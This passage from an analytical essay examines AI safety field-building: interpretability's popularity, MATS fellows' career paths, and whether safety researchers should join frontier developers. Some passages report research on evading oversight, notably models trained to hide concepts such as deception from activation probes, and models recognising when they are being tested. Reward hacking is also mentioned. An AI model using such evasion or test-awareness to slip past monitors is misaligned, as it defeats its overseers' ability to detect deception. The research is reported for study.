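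By 2026, companies were using interpretability to check models before release. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Anthropic published a method in May that turns a model's activations into readable text, and used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. The method indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real conversations. This is useful to evaluators but falls short of what Segerie was asking for, because a model can recognise a test without deceiving anyone, and the readable description of its activations could be wrong.

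Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied to Segerie that it is very hard to predict what basic science will be good for. On this view, a list of foreseeable uses is a poor way to judge interpretability, because it may omit the most important one.

This argument is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that research without a clear use has no value, but it's much less helpful for deciding how many people should do the research. In the model, the ideal share depends only on the average of the weights we consider possible. If we think interpretability's weight is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, its ideal share is 25%, the same as if we were sure the weight was 25%. Uncertainty increases the ideal share only if it makes us think the average is higher than we had assumed. The argument also applies to other basic research, such as mathematical theories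 of agents, which has far fewer researchers.

Uncertainty is a reason to keep some researchers in every area and move them as the field learns more. MATS considered this when choosing mentors, asking whether supporting a line of research would reveal something useful even if the research failed.

Another objection is that people choose interpretability because they can make progress in it, and that harder problems matter more. Researchers do have an incentive to choose tractable problems. MATS fellows worry about their publication records, and someone with three months to write a paper will prefer a problem that is likely to produce one.

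Defenders of interpretability can answer that an area is worth joining partly because it is making progress. If a problem is extremely important but nobody knows how to start, ten more researchers may add nothing. The weights used to compare research areas already account for this, so a researcher may be right to choose a slightly less important area where they can get results.

The answer works only if publishable results are also progress on safety, and sparse autoencoders give reason to doubt that they are. They were the busiest interpretability topic in Arb's review, with 44 papers and posts and an estimated 50 to 100 full-time staff. Yet *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper that MATS lists with its winter 2025 cohort, found little advantage in using them to detect concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them under four difficult conditions, including very few examples and mislabelled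 ones. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the results. The paper acknowledges that they may still be useful for other purposes. But dozens of people had published about them before anyone established whether they outperformed simpler methods at a practical task.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised the field for deferring to a few prominent figures. If he is right, the number of people who choose interpretability is poor evidence of its value. The choices of twenty-eight fellows would be some evidence if each had studied the alternatives, but if they picked interpretability because they admire Olah or Nanda, their choices would reflect only those two researchers' opinions.

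In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also argue that large networks are complex systems that can't be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. They would rather researchers studied patterns across a whole network.

Newcomers can't judge every line of research for themselves, so they have to defer to someone. The danger is that they defer to too few people. MATS's advisory board addresses this only in part. It spreads the choice of mentors over twelve advisers who work in companies, non-profits, think tanks and grant-making, and a typical application got four reviews. But fellows still depend on mentors chosen by people they may never meet. When MATS described the process, it kept the advisers' names private to encourage honest ratings, and one reader complained that outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether to trust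 the advisers. MATS later named some of them.

Interpretability may attract people who would otherwise do no safety work, which is the most serious difficulty for critics. Segerie himself considered outreach one of the better arguments for it. Suppose 150 of 600 safety researchers work on interpretability, and 100 physicists join them who would otherwise have stayed in physics. Interpretability's share rises from 25% to about 36%, but nobody has left evaluations or governance, and the field as a whole is better off. The share can therefore exceed the ideal without anyone having made a mistake.

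MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have been doing without the programme. Of those who answered, 24% would have done alignment research on their own and 13% with a mentor, while 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment and 13% would have taken classes. So the programme probably brought a good number of them into full-time safety work, at least for that winter. MATS didn't publish the answers by subject, so it is unclear whether interpretability brought in more newcomers than evaluations did.

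Newcomers also take up places and mentors' time. Of the mentors MATS surveyed that winter, 95% said taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. When a programme has 80 places, a physicist who gets one for interpretability may displace someone who would have worked on control. The argument that interpretability attracts new people is therefore much stronger for online tutorials, which have unlimited places, than for selective programmes. This makes MATS's decision to cut interpretability reasonable even if the subject's wider popularity does no harm.

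### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

If interpretability researchers change course when their methods disappoint, outsiders have less reason to worry about the field's size. One test came in December 2025, when Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were adopting a "pragmatic" approach. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) defines this as working directly on concrete safety problems with simple tools, such as probes and steering, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. Researchers check their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for their eventual goals.

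Evidence probably prompted the change. Three people who signed the announcement, Nanda, Josh Engels and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also co-wrote the paper that found so little advantage in sparse autoencoders, a method closely associated with their field. They changed their strategy after publishing that disappointing result. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards research with nearer-term uses.

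The deference that Hendrycks dislikes could be useful here. If many newcomers follow Nanda into a line of research that proves unproductive, they may leave it just as readily when he does. Their deference would have been a bigger problem if he had refused to change his mind.

The correction came more than two years after Segerie's critique, however, and in the meantime programmes had trained several groups of fellows in the older methods. It also hasn't reached everyone. Arb estimated in 2025 that 30 to 60 people worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit seeking a mathematical theory of how networks produce their behaviour, took fellows through MATS in summer 2026.

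Some researchers think the pragmatists gave up too soon. Within days of the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published an argument that full understanding is still worth pursuing and that progress towards it is real. Shone and Dunlap's 2026 finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once gives this view some new support. If neurons mix concepts less than people thought, reverse engineering may be easier than it looked when DeepMind's team turned away from it.

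Relying on simple tools also carries a technical risk. In *Neural Chameleons*, another of the papers listed by MATS, McGuinness and colleagues trained language models to hide concepts from probes. During training, the prompt named the concept a probe was meant to detect, and the model learned to change its activations so that the probe missed it. The training concepts were all harmless, such as HTML or a particular language, but the models could then hide concepts they hadn't been trained on, including deception, and evade probes they hadn't encountered. Combining several probes or using more complex ones reduced the evasion but didn't eliminate it.

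The experiment shows that a probe that works well on today's proxy tasks could fail on a model that has learned to avoid it, which is the case people worry about most. The researchers trained these models to hide things, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models do it. Supporters of full reverse engineering could argue that it would be harder to fool. That may be true, but nobody can test it until such methods work on large models.

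The complaint about tractable problems also applies, in part, to the pragmatic approach. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Nanda starts by asking what stands between the present and a good outcome when very capable AI arrives, then concentrates on the problems that researchers can study on current models. Starting from what matters is better than starting from what is publishable. But concentrating on current models still excludes problems they don't show, and some of the most dangerous behaviour may be among them.

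So far, the turn has changed what interpretability researchers do more than how many there are. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows and says he wants to take more. His stream accepts any method that suits the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes, without looking at activations. Arb does not classify that work as interpretability. If more of Nanda's fellows do it, interpretability's official share could stay at about a quarter while many of the people counted in it are working on oversight.

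## How recruitment through interpretability can add to capabilities work

The other worry about interpretability's popularity is that it helps frontier developers do more capabilities work. Someone who takes an interpretability job at one of these companies might later move to a capabilities team. If they stay, their safety work might also improve the product, or they might discover something that helps their colleagues design stronger models. Their papers might also make the company look careful, and so attract engineers who never do any safety work. There are some figures on people changing teams but almost none on recruitment through a company's reputation, which could easily involve more people.

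### Moving to a capabilities team

Safety researchers at frontier developers pick up skills that capabilities teams want. One alumnus about to join a safety team at Anthropic told MATS that they hoped to do useful alignment research, but also to get engineering experience at a frontier developer, build career capital and save money. That experience would make it easier to switch to capabilities work, though the alumnus's statement doesn't suggest that they planned to.

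Their employer might also want them to move. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that managers can tell safety staff to do research they never signed up for, and dismiss those who refuse. A footnote in the post, which is on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a rumour that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing Gemini for launch. Remmelt heard this third-hand and couldn't confirm it. If it was true, a survey of people's jobs could have missed it, because the researchers would still have belonged to the safety team.

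MATS has published more than most on what its alumni do. In its 2024 alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities. MATS later added a correction describing three such alumni. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third worked on start-ups meant to boost AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work. Two of the three had replied too late for MATS to include in its statistics. Adding them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, though this is too high if others also replied late.

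A MATS director had earlier put the figure at 3.7%, without saying how many people it covered. Either 2 out of 54 or 3 out of 81 would give that percentage, so the director was probably using a different set of replies, and the gap between 3.7% and 1.4% may reflect a difference of only one or two people.

The alumni who didn't reply matter much more. There were about 85 of them, and if a fraction *p* worked on capabilities, the true share was

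(1 + 85*p*)/157

The true share was about 6% if *p* was 10%, and over 11% if *p* was 20%. *p* could well be higher than 1.4%, because someone who has left safety research for a pretraining team has less reason to fill in a survey about their safety career.

A newer figure suggests that it was, or that more people have moved since. In 2026, someone from MATS commented on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grant-maker at the funder Coefficient Giving, that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS has reported for those who finished before 2025, then about 10% work on capabilities. The ratio came from records that track alumni over time, which would show job changes made after the survey. But the commenter didn't say what counted as a capabilities job.

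Another estimate, based on the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships including MATS, is that about 4.5%, or roughly 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. The person who made it worked quickly, using AI tools and their own judgement. Some of the 30 may work in policy or operations, and several of the fellowships train people for governance or journalism, so the share among technical researchers could be higher or lower.

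| Estimate | People covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS director, 2024 | Surveyed alumni, number not given | 3.7% on capabilities |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 who replied | 1.4% on capabilities |
| The same survey with two late replies | 74 | 4.1% on capabilities |
| The same survey if 10% of the others worked on capabilities | About 157 | 6% on capabilities |
| Profiles from nine fellowships | 647 | 4.5% at frontier developers, outside safety teams |
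| MATS ratio of 8 to 1, 2026 | Alumni followed over time | About 10% on capabilities |

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent programmes. It warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. MATS published the results by type of employer, so readers can't tell a safety researcher at Anthropic from someone on its pretraining team.

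None of these sources separates interpretability researchers from everyone else. The closest evidence is Nanda's own record, in which all seven of his former fellows at frontier developers were still doing interpretability in 2025. Seven people are too few to rule out a substantial rate of movement to capabilities work, and even a low rate adds up. If 3% of safety recruits moved to capabilities each year, about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵) would have moved after five years. MATS ran its 2024 survey within about two and a half years of its first programme, so most of that movement would not have happened yet.

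People also move from capabilities to safety work. The MATS director mentioned an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a frontier developer and transferred to safety projects as soon as they could.

Whether 10% is a bad result depends on how many capabilities researchers it takes to cancel out one safety researcher. A common argument is that each safety researcher adds more because safety has far fewer people. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher to 7. If only the ratio matters, a programme in this example breaks even when it adds ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the same ratio as the existing workforce. The person from MATS thought the real break-even point was probably closer to 100, and by that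 standard MATS is doing extremely well.

But the ratio doesn't measure how quickly AI advances. If both groups doubled, the ratio would stay the same, yet dangerous systems would probably arrive sooner, and legislatures wouldn't work any faster. Another commenter objected that some safety research makes today's models behave well enough to sell without helping to control much more capable ones. A researcher doing that kind of work would count as a safety researcher in every row of the table.

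### Safety work that improves the product

Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He discussed the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, developed RLHF to steer models. It also turned systems that only continued text into systems that followed instructions, which helped to make ChatGPT possible and brought a great deal of money into the industry. Kidd compared this to an aeroplane, saying that people have a reason to ask for a faster engine once they see that the plane will land where they want.

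He was undecided about whether RLHF had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. The idea was already in circulation, and he thought someone else would soon have developed it. He also doubted that the world would have gained much from another year or two without ChatGPT, because so few people worked on safety at the time. That second point holds only if the safety field would have stayed small until a product like ChatGPT drew attention to the risks. Kidd thinks this is roughly what happened, but there is no way to test it.

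Nanda is more comfortable with the overlap, since he judges a project by whether it advances safety more than capabilities in general. He told 80,000 Hours that a project that advanced both a lot "might be excellent". Companies already lose business when models invent facts, are jailbroken or engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Nanda expects the problems that worry him most to become commercial problems too.

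Nanda has argued that companies aren't efficient enough to fix everything that hurts sales without help from safety researchers. When a problem becomes urgent, engineers usually add training examples that show the model the right behaviour, because that is quick and often works. He doesn't think this approach would work for deception, and he wants better methods to be ready before anyone urgently needs them.

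His reply also suggests that his argument is strongest when a safety researcher fixes a problem the company would soon have fixed anyway and develops a safety method it would have neglected, such as one for catching deception. The fix does little to speed up capabilities, and most of the safety benefit is due to the researcher.

His test is harder to apply to research that would not have happened otherwise and has large effects on both safety and capabilities. Suppose a line of research brings safety forward by *S* months and dangerous capabilities forward by *C* months. Safety researchers then have *C* fewer months to prepare, so the net gain is *S* − *C* months. This is two months both when *S* = 3 and *C* = 1 and when *S* = 12 and *C* = 10.

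Safety researchers aren't the only people who need time, though. Governments have to pass laws, and hospitals and banks have to secure their computers. If a month of all that preparation is worth half as much as a month of safety research, the gain becomes

*S* − 1.5*C*

The smaller project is still worth 1.5 months, but the larger one now does harm equal to three months, even though it advances safety more than capabilities. Nanda's test therefore needs a margin that grows with the effect on capabilities.

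The researcher who wants to do the project is not the ideal person to estimate *S* and *C*. One participant in an online argument about this complained that people in the field get away with asking others to trust their intuitions, and proposed measuring both effects. A researcher would give a model general ability tests and a safety test, such as detecting hidden malicious behaviour, before and after applying the new method.

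This kind of measurement would work well for something like a probe that detects requests for help with cybercrime, which should catch more misuse while leaving the model's general scores about the same. But it would miss effects outside the model, such as the investment that followed ChatGPT. It would also miss a case in which weak safeguards were delaying a new model's release and a better probe allowed the company to release it earlier.

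Companies also choose which safety methods to use, and their criteria favour methods that are good for the product. According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model ask whether a method solves a problem they care about, whether it harms performance, how much it adds to running costs and how hard it is to build in. Academic papers on monitoring, for example, often don't check whether a monitor would keep interrupting ordinary users. A method that passes all four tests may be excellent for safety, but one that makes models safer and noticeably worse probably won't be used.

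Nanda thinks commercial uses can make safety uses easier to adopt. Once a technique is part of the system, engineers know how to run it and what resources it needs, and it is much easier to persuade them to add a variant that matters for safety. This seems plausible, but it means the product benefits first. If the safety variant never follows, the researcher will have spent those years improving the product.

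### Findings that inform model design

Interpretability could also help capabilities researchers build better models from the start. The usual example is Hyena, a model design for long texts whose developers credited tests from mechanistic interpretability. They also cited Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a network that detect a repeated sequence and continue it. These citations are good evidence that Hyena's developers read interpretability research, but much weaker evidence that they needed it. The person who offered Hyena as an example also wasn't sure that it would deliver what its developers promised.

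A more general argument is that engineers in other fields rely on tools to see inside what they build. Graphics programmers, for example, can inspect each stage of rendering when an image comes out wrong. One commenter thought it absurd that people train enormous networks without comparable tools, and expected good interpretability tools to speed up progress dramatically. A sceptic asked for a single major advance that had depended on interpretability research, and believed such research had done almost nothing for capabilities so far.

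The sceptic was right to ask for examples, but public ones aren't a reliable guide to what happens inside companies. If an interpretability team found a fault in a training run and the company fixed it, the company would have little reason to tell its competitors. The lack of good examples is therefore better evidence that interpretability hasn't shaped published model designs than that it hasn't helped with everyday debugging.

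Large companies also have trouble changing a model's basic design. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone who tried would have to deal with the pretraining team, the engineers who run the finished model and almost everyone else, since the change would affect all of them. Those teams would presumably be more willing if the new design made models much better, so designs that improve performance probably face less resistance than designs that are only easier to interpret.

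Recruitment matters less here than in the other cases, because capabilities researchers can read a published paper wherever its author works. Kidd pointed out that people outside the frontier developers do excellent interpretability research on openly available models such as Qwen and Llama. A researcher who turned down Anthropic and published the same findings from a university could help Anthropic's model designers almost as much, and would help their rivals equally. Working at the company matters mainly when the findings stay private, or when interpretability and pretraining staff work together, as in Anthropic's group on more interpretable designs.

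### A reputation that attracts engineers

Remmelt's post gives four reasons why a safety researcher does harm, on average, by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. First, general methods for making AI safe can't keep up with the growing complexity of the models and their connections to the outside world. Second, safety research helps companies sell products, and findings about dangerous capabilities can inspire others to build them. Third, competition pushes companies and their staff towards commercial work. Finally, looking serious about safety helps a company lobby politicians, win customers and "recruit idealistic capability researchers". Remmelt calls this safety-washing, and one of the post's two examples of it is a jibe about "pretty visualisations of what's going on inside AI".

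In the comments, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt restated the central argument, and Remmelt accepted his version. It holds that when a safety team does better work, the company looks much safer but becomes only slightly safer. Outsiders who think a company is safe are less likely to restrict it, so it can keep building more capable models. According to the argument, the harm from this exceeds the good the team does.

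The post has very little evidence, and no data on why engineers join these companies. Apart from the rumour about DeepMind, its only supporting anecdote is about a safety researcher at one of the companies who offered to read Remmelt's work and never got back in touch. Remmelt thought they must have been too busy.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion followed from the premise but doubted the premise itself. He thought imperfect safety methods might work for long enough to be useful, and that a team that monitored dangerous capabilities well could make its own company look less safe. He was also sceptical that regulators and investors could tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a good researcher who stays away does little to damage the company's reputation. Remmelt called this a fair argument.

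This argument is less convincing when the outsiders are engineers. An investor may not know whether Anthropic's interpretability papers are any good, but a machine learning engineer can read them and form an opinion. Potential recruits are probably more sensitive to the quality of a company's research than any other group it might want to impress.

There is better evidence that people who care about safety go straight into other jobs at these companies. In 2023, Remmelt complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed jobs such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, alongside a promise that staff had "handpicked" the jobs to help with the world's most pressing problems. The organisation removed one OpenAI listing that looked too focused on capabilities, and in February 2024, after the post appeared, it removed a listing for a prompt engineer at Anthropic. It also restored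 links it had accidentally deleted to an article on the pros and cons of working at such companies.

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours defended the policy, saying that for some readers, working at a frontier developer could be the best career step even if the job had nothing to do with safety. Both sides knew that an organisation with many safety-minded readers was directing some of them to non-safety jobs, but they disagreed about whether this was harmful. Neither had figures on how many people took those jobs or how many had first become interested because of interpretability. Anthropic's fellowship, which has tracks in reinforcement learning and engineering, is another way into a frontier developer.

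*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. No frontier developer's research was among the common answers. The closest answer, mentioned by 2%, was a pair of training camps run by Redwood Research, one of them in mechanistic interpretability.

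This suggests that interpretability was not what brought most safety-minded people into the field in the early 2020s. However, Coefficient Giving funded many of the programmes on the list and found some of its respondents through them. Most answers also reflected events from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability became so popular. The survey would also have missed most of the people Remmelt had in mind, because an engineer who joined a product team after reading an Anthropic paper would have been unlikely to receive it.

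Job advertisements show where such engineers might end up. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the openings that leading developers listed in early March. They work with Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
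| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales) | 11% | 17% |

About seven in eight openings at Anthropic were outside research. Some were for improving Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic was also looking for people to build reinforcement learning environments, and one team wanted these to be long and highly realistic. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips.

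As Denain and Hutcheson point out, openings are a poor guide to a company's existing staff, because a team with 20 advertisements could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A single advertisement could also lead to ten hires or none. Denain and Hutcheson's research category doesn't separate safety from capabilities, and advertisements don't show why people applied. The figures show that most of the openings are in neither safety nor research, so there are many more chances for a good reputation to attract people to other work.

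As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's reputation for safety was the deciding reason that 2% of its more than 5,000 staff joined. That would be about 100 people, four times the size of its interpretability team in mid-2025. If 3% of that 25-person team moved to capabilities each year, fewer than four would have moved after five years. Some of the 100 would be in sales or on safety teams, and interpretability is only one source of the company's reputation. But interpretability could add more people to capabilities work by attracting other recruits than through its own researchers changing teams, even if each paper persuades very few people.

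How much these recruits add depends on who would have had the job otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* replied that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The company would still safety-wash, only slightly less well, and its staff as a whole would care less about safety. The commenter thought this change in the staff mattered a good deal, because the beliefs of people who work together tend to converge.

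The amount of work that the company gains is easy to put into numbers. If a recruit does *q* units of work a year, their replacement would have done *r*, and the job would have stayed empty for a fraction *u* of the year, the recruit adds

*q* − *r*(1 − *u*)

in the first year. With *q* = 1, *r* = 0.9 and no delay, the recruit adds only 0.1. If the company would have needed three months to find the replacement, the recruit adds 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.33. Scarce specialists therefore add much more than people whom the company could easily replace.

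Remmelt answered that this was reasoning about one person at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these companies, many people would reconsider at once, and the companies would have to hire from a weaker pool. In the formula, *r* would fall and *u* would rise. Remmelt preferred that outcome, even if the replacement hires were less talented and looked less trustworthy.

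A boycott of this kind would probably have had more effect when the companies were small and hired much of their staff from the safety community. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that safety programmes are likely to speed up capabilities much less in future than they did in the past, because so many other people now want to work in AI. The LessWrong commenter thought it was probably good for safety-minded people to take even capabilities jobs, because they would do about the same work as anyone else but bring their concerns with them.

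## What safety-minded staff can do inside a company and outside one

People concerned about AI who join a frontier developer do good there only if their work is useful or they change what the company decides. They also give up whatever they would have done elsewhere. Most arguments about joining are about the size of these effects, so it helps to combine them in a single estimate.

### The candidate's calculation

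Suppose a candidate measures everything in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the good that an average safety researcher does in a year. The net effect of working at a frontier developer for a year is

*N* = (*S* − *R*) + *I* − *C* − *O*

Here *S* is the value of the candidate's own safety work at the company, and *R* is the value of the work the company's next choice would have done. *I* is the good the candidate does by influencing decisions, and *C* is the harm from anything they add to capabilities. *O* is what the world loses because they turned down a job outside, which is the difference between the value of the work they would have done there and that of the person who fills the job instead.

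Take an interpretability researcher with one offer from a frontier developer and another from a non-profit. All the numbers are invented. At the company she would do 1.5 researcher-years of good, because the models and colleagues there are excellent, but the next candidate would have managed 1.1. She expects her influence to be worth 0.1 and her contribution to capabilities to cost 0.2. At the non-profit she would do 1.2 and its next choice would do 0.6, so *O* is 0.6. The total is

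*N* = (1.5 − 1.1) + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.3

and she should join the non-profit. It is a close decision, though, and changing a single assumption can reverse it:

| Changed assumption | New value of *N* |
|---|---|
| The company would need six months to find someone else | +0.25 |
| The non-profit's next choice is nearly as good as she is (*O* = 0.2) | +0.1 |
| Her influence is worth 0.5 | +0.1 |
| She adds nothing to capabilities | −0.1 |

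Her contribution to capabilities doesn't change the conclusion here, because the total is negative even without it. It would matter more if she were likely to move to capabilities work, as somewhere between 1% and 10% of MATS alumni seem to have done. It also matters a great deal who would take each job if she didn't. She could learn something about them by asking both employers how long the post has been open and how strong the other applicants are.

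Influence is much harder to ask about. If *p* is a researcher's chance of changing an important decision in a given year, and *D* is the value of that change, then her influence is *I* = *pD*. If *D* is 100 researcher-years, an influence of 0.1 means that *p* is 0.1%, and an influence of 0.5 means that *p* is 0.5%. Nobody can tell those two chances apart in advance, yet she should refuse the job if the lower one is right and take it if the higher one is. If she wants the job for other reasons, she will find it easy to settle on the higher number.

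The sum includes only the difference that one person makes, not the company's overall effect on the world. Carlsmith reasoned similarly before he joined Anthropic. He thought the company was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He didn't regard that question as decisive, and he gave more weight to whether his own work there would do good. He knew people who seemed to be doing good at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful. He also said that much of his uncertainty was about what he might have done elsewhere (the term *O*), but he kept the details private.

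### The case for influence from inside

Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to doubt that a safety team could achieve much. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought of a company as something like the stock market, where any easy profit has already been taken. He assumed that if a safety measure would make the company money, someone was already working on it, and if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it. But financial markets have many people whose whole job is to spot inefficiencies, while companies generally have nobody who looks for them across the whole organisation, least of all for ways to improve safety.

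Nanda also thinks machine learning staff leave openings for safety teams by preferring to fix problems that clearly exist today, because future ones are so hard to predict. He considers this reasonable in most cases, but some safety problems are subtle and take a long time to fix, so somebody has to start early. Often no one objects to the work, but it still won't happen for years unless the safety team does it.

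Large companies also spread their decisions among many people. Busy managers rely on advisers, and a question reaches the most senior people only if it is important or enough staff disagree about it. Nanda thinks a researcher can have a lot of influence as a neutral technical adviser whom these managers trust. He wants DeepMind's safety team to point out when a claim about danger is scaremongering, because otherwise managers won't listen when something is worrying. He credits his manager, Rohin Shah, with making DeepMind safer largely by being this kind of adviser.

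Written safety policies can give such advisers an opening. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and calls for safeguards once a model reaches them. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks. According to Nanda, the warning created a lot of interest in building safeguards before later models became dangerous. He calls it a managed crisis, which prompts people to act as a real crisis would, but without the damage.

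An outsider who invents a good safety method has a harder time getting a company to use it. Nanda's team knows which evaluations matter to the people who build Gemini, including some that aren't public, and can write the code itself. He advises outside researchers to aim for results convincing enough that a company's safety team will take over the work. He thinks Redwood Research and METR do this well because they talk to company staff throughout a project instead of waiting until the end to present results.

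Safety-minded staff may have some kinds of influence only inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that only a competitive frontier developer can reduce AI risk in certain ways. He is hardly neutral, since he is married to the company's president. Carlsmith similarly argues that a company can help efforts to slow AI development by supporting regulation, sharing evidence of danger in a way others will believe, and showing what careful testing looks like. He is responding to the common view that outsiders should lead these efforts because companies will resist limits on themselves.

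Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to work at these companies. Nanda's account is more useful than the others because he explains how the influence works. An applicant can check parts of it by asking the team which of its methods the company has adopted and who made those decisions.

### Doubts about influence

Beth Barnes, who founded METR and used to work at OpenAI, is more pessimistic. As Rob Wiblin summarised her view to Nanda, many technical people join a frontier developer hoping to affect its big decisions, but doing so takes specialised skills in talking to everyone involved and building agreement. Machine learning researchers spend most of their time on research and, on this view, may not be good at office politics.

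Nanda thought there was some truth in this. He sometimes meets people who assume that caring about safety and working at a frontier developer will be enough, and he thinks they would do much better with a plan. But most people who improve safety at DeepMind don't try to steer the company themselves. They support a few senior people who deal with the rest of the organisation, by showing that a technique works, making it more efficient or writing the code. A busy manager can agree to use finished code much more easily than assign engineers to write it.

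With this answer, the case for joining still holds, but the calculation changes. If a junior researcher affects decisions only by producing good research for Shah to use, *S* already includes that benefit, so the researcher shouldn't count it again under *I*. For most recruits, *I* is probably close to zero at first. It may grow if they stay long enough to become senior, but staying also gives them more time to drift into other work.

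A company can also influence its safety staff by choosing which projects to support. According to a second-hand account from a forum commenter, Leo Gao of OpenAI has said that the company heavily favours safety work that also increases capabilities. Nanda might not object, since he thinks good safety work usually makes models more useful. But this preference would be more troubling for research on problems that don't yet hurt the product, which is the work outsiders most want safety teams to do.

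The same commenter thought safety teams at most companies mainly reassure the public and stop models from disobeying in ways that limit their usefulness. Someone else called this very false of DeepMind and Anthropic and fairly false of OpenAI, and expected a team's value to depend on how well it found improvements the rest of the company wouldn't resist. Preventing a model from helping with bioterrorism is an easy case, because no company wants that.

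Nanda thinks only a few people are suited to working at the most careless company, even if a safety-minded recruit there would replace someone with no interest in safety. Anyone who takes such a job needs experience of getting things done in organisations, enough initiative to create their own opportunities, and the temperament to work happily with colleagues they disagree with on important questions. They also need to be unusually independent thinkers. Nanda says he finds it hard to hold a very different view from the people around him, and that anyone who finds it at least as hard probably shouldn't take the job.

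### Salaries, colleagues and judgement

Nanda's last condition points to a risk that the calculation leaves out: the person making the calculation may change. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that many of her colleagues at OpenAI, if asked the right series of questions, would put the chance that their work led to everyone's death at 10% or 20%. She felt that the number "wasn't really connecting" with what they did.

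Barnes compares this to the Manhattan Project. Several scientists joined it despite hating the idea of the bomb, because they feared that Germany would be the only country to have one. When that danger passed, nearly all of them stayed, and Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left. She sees a parallel in AI companies that say they must be first because a rival is less careful, and then don't change course when the facts about the rival change.

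The comparison is only suggestive, since the war with Japan gave scientists another reason to stay, but it offers a practical test. Before joining, a candidate could write down what would make them leave and give the list to a friend outside the company. Carlsmith did something close to this in public when he wrote that he would see being unable to do roughly as much public writing as he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

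Carlsmith had negotiated the terms beforehand. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure. He was already a well-known writer on AI risk when he negotiated, and a recent graduate may have much less bargaining power.

Owning company shares can also discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could afford for his Anthropic shares to lose value. A commenter on his post asked why he would take shares at all. Carlsmith's job involves judgements about Claude's character, and the commenter thought that someone in that position shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Suppose an employee holds $3 million in shares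 and a frank warning would cut the price by 5%. Giving the warning would cost them $150,000, even if nobody at the company pressured them.

Carlsmith pointed out that anyone who invests in AI stocks, including people outside the companies, has a weaker version of this conflict. An employee whose shares trade publicly can reduce the conflict by selling them when the rules allow, but selling doesn't remove the conflict created by a salary or friends at work.

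Colleagues may be the stronger influence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, 80,000 Hours founder Ben Todd discussed how much peers matter when safety-minded people join frontier developers, and how important it is to keep questioning one's own motives. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, which may now be harder at Anthropic. Nolan describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, and employees may see less of outside friends who have given up on the company.

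Carlsmith also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. If they all work in one place, they may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer, and one company's failure would affect all of them. He decided his job was worth it anyway, but admitted he was adding to the problem.

### Statements, resignations and a delay

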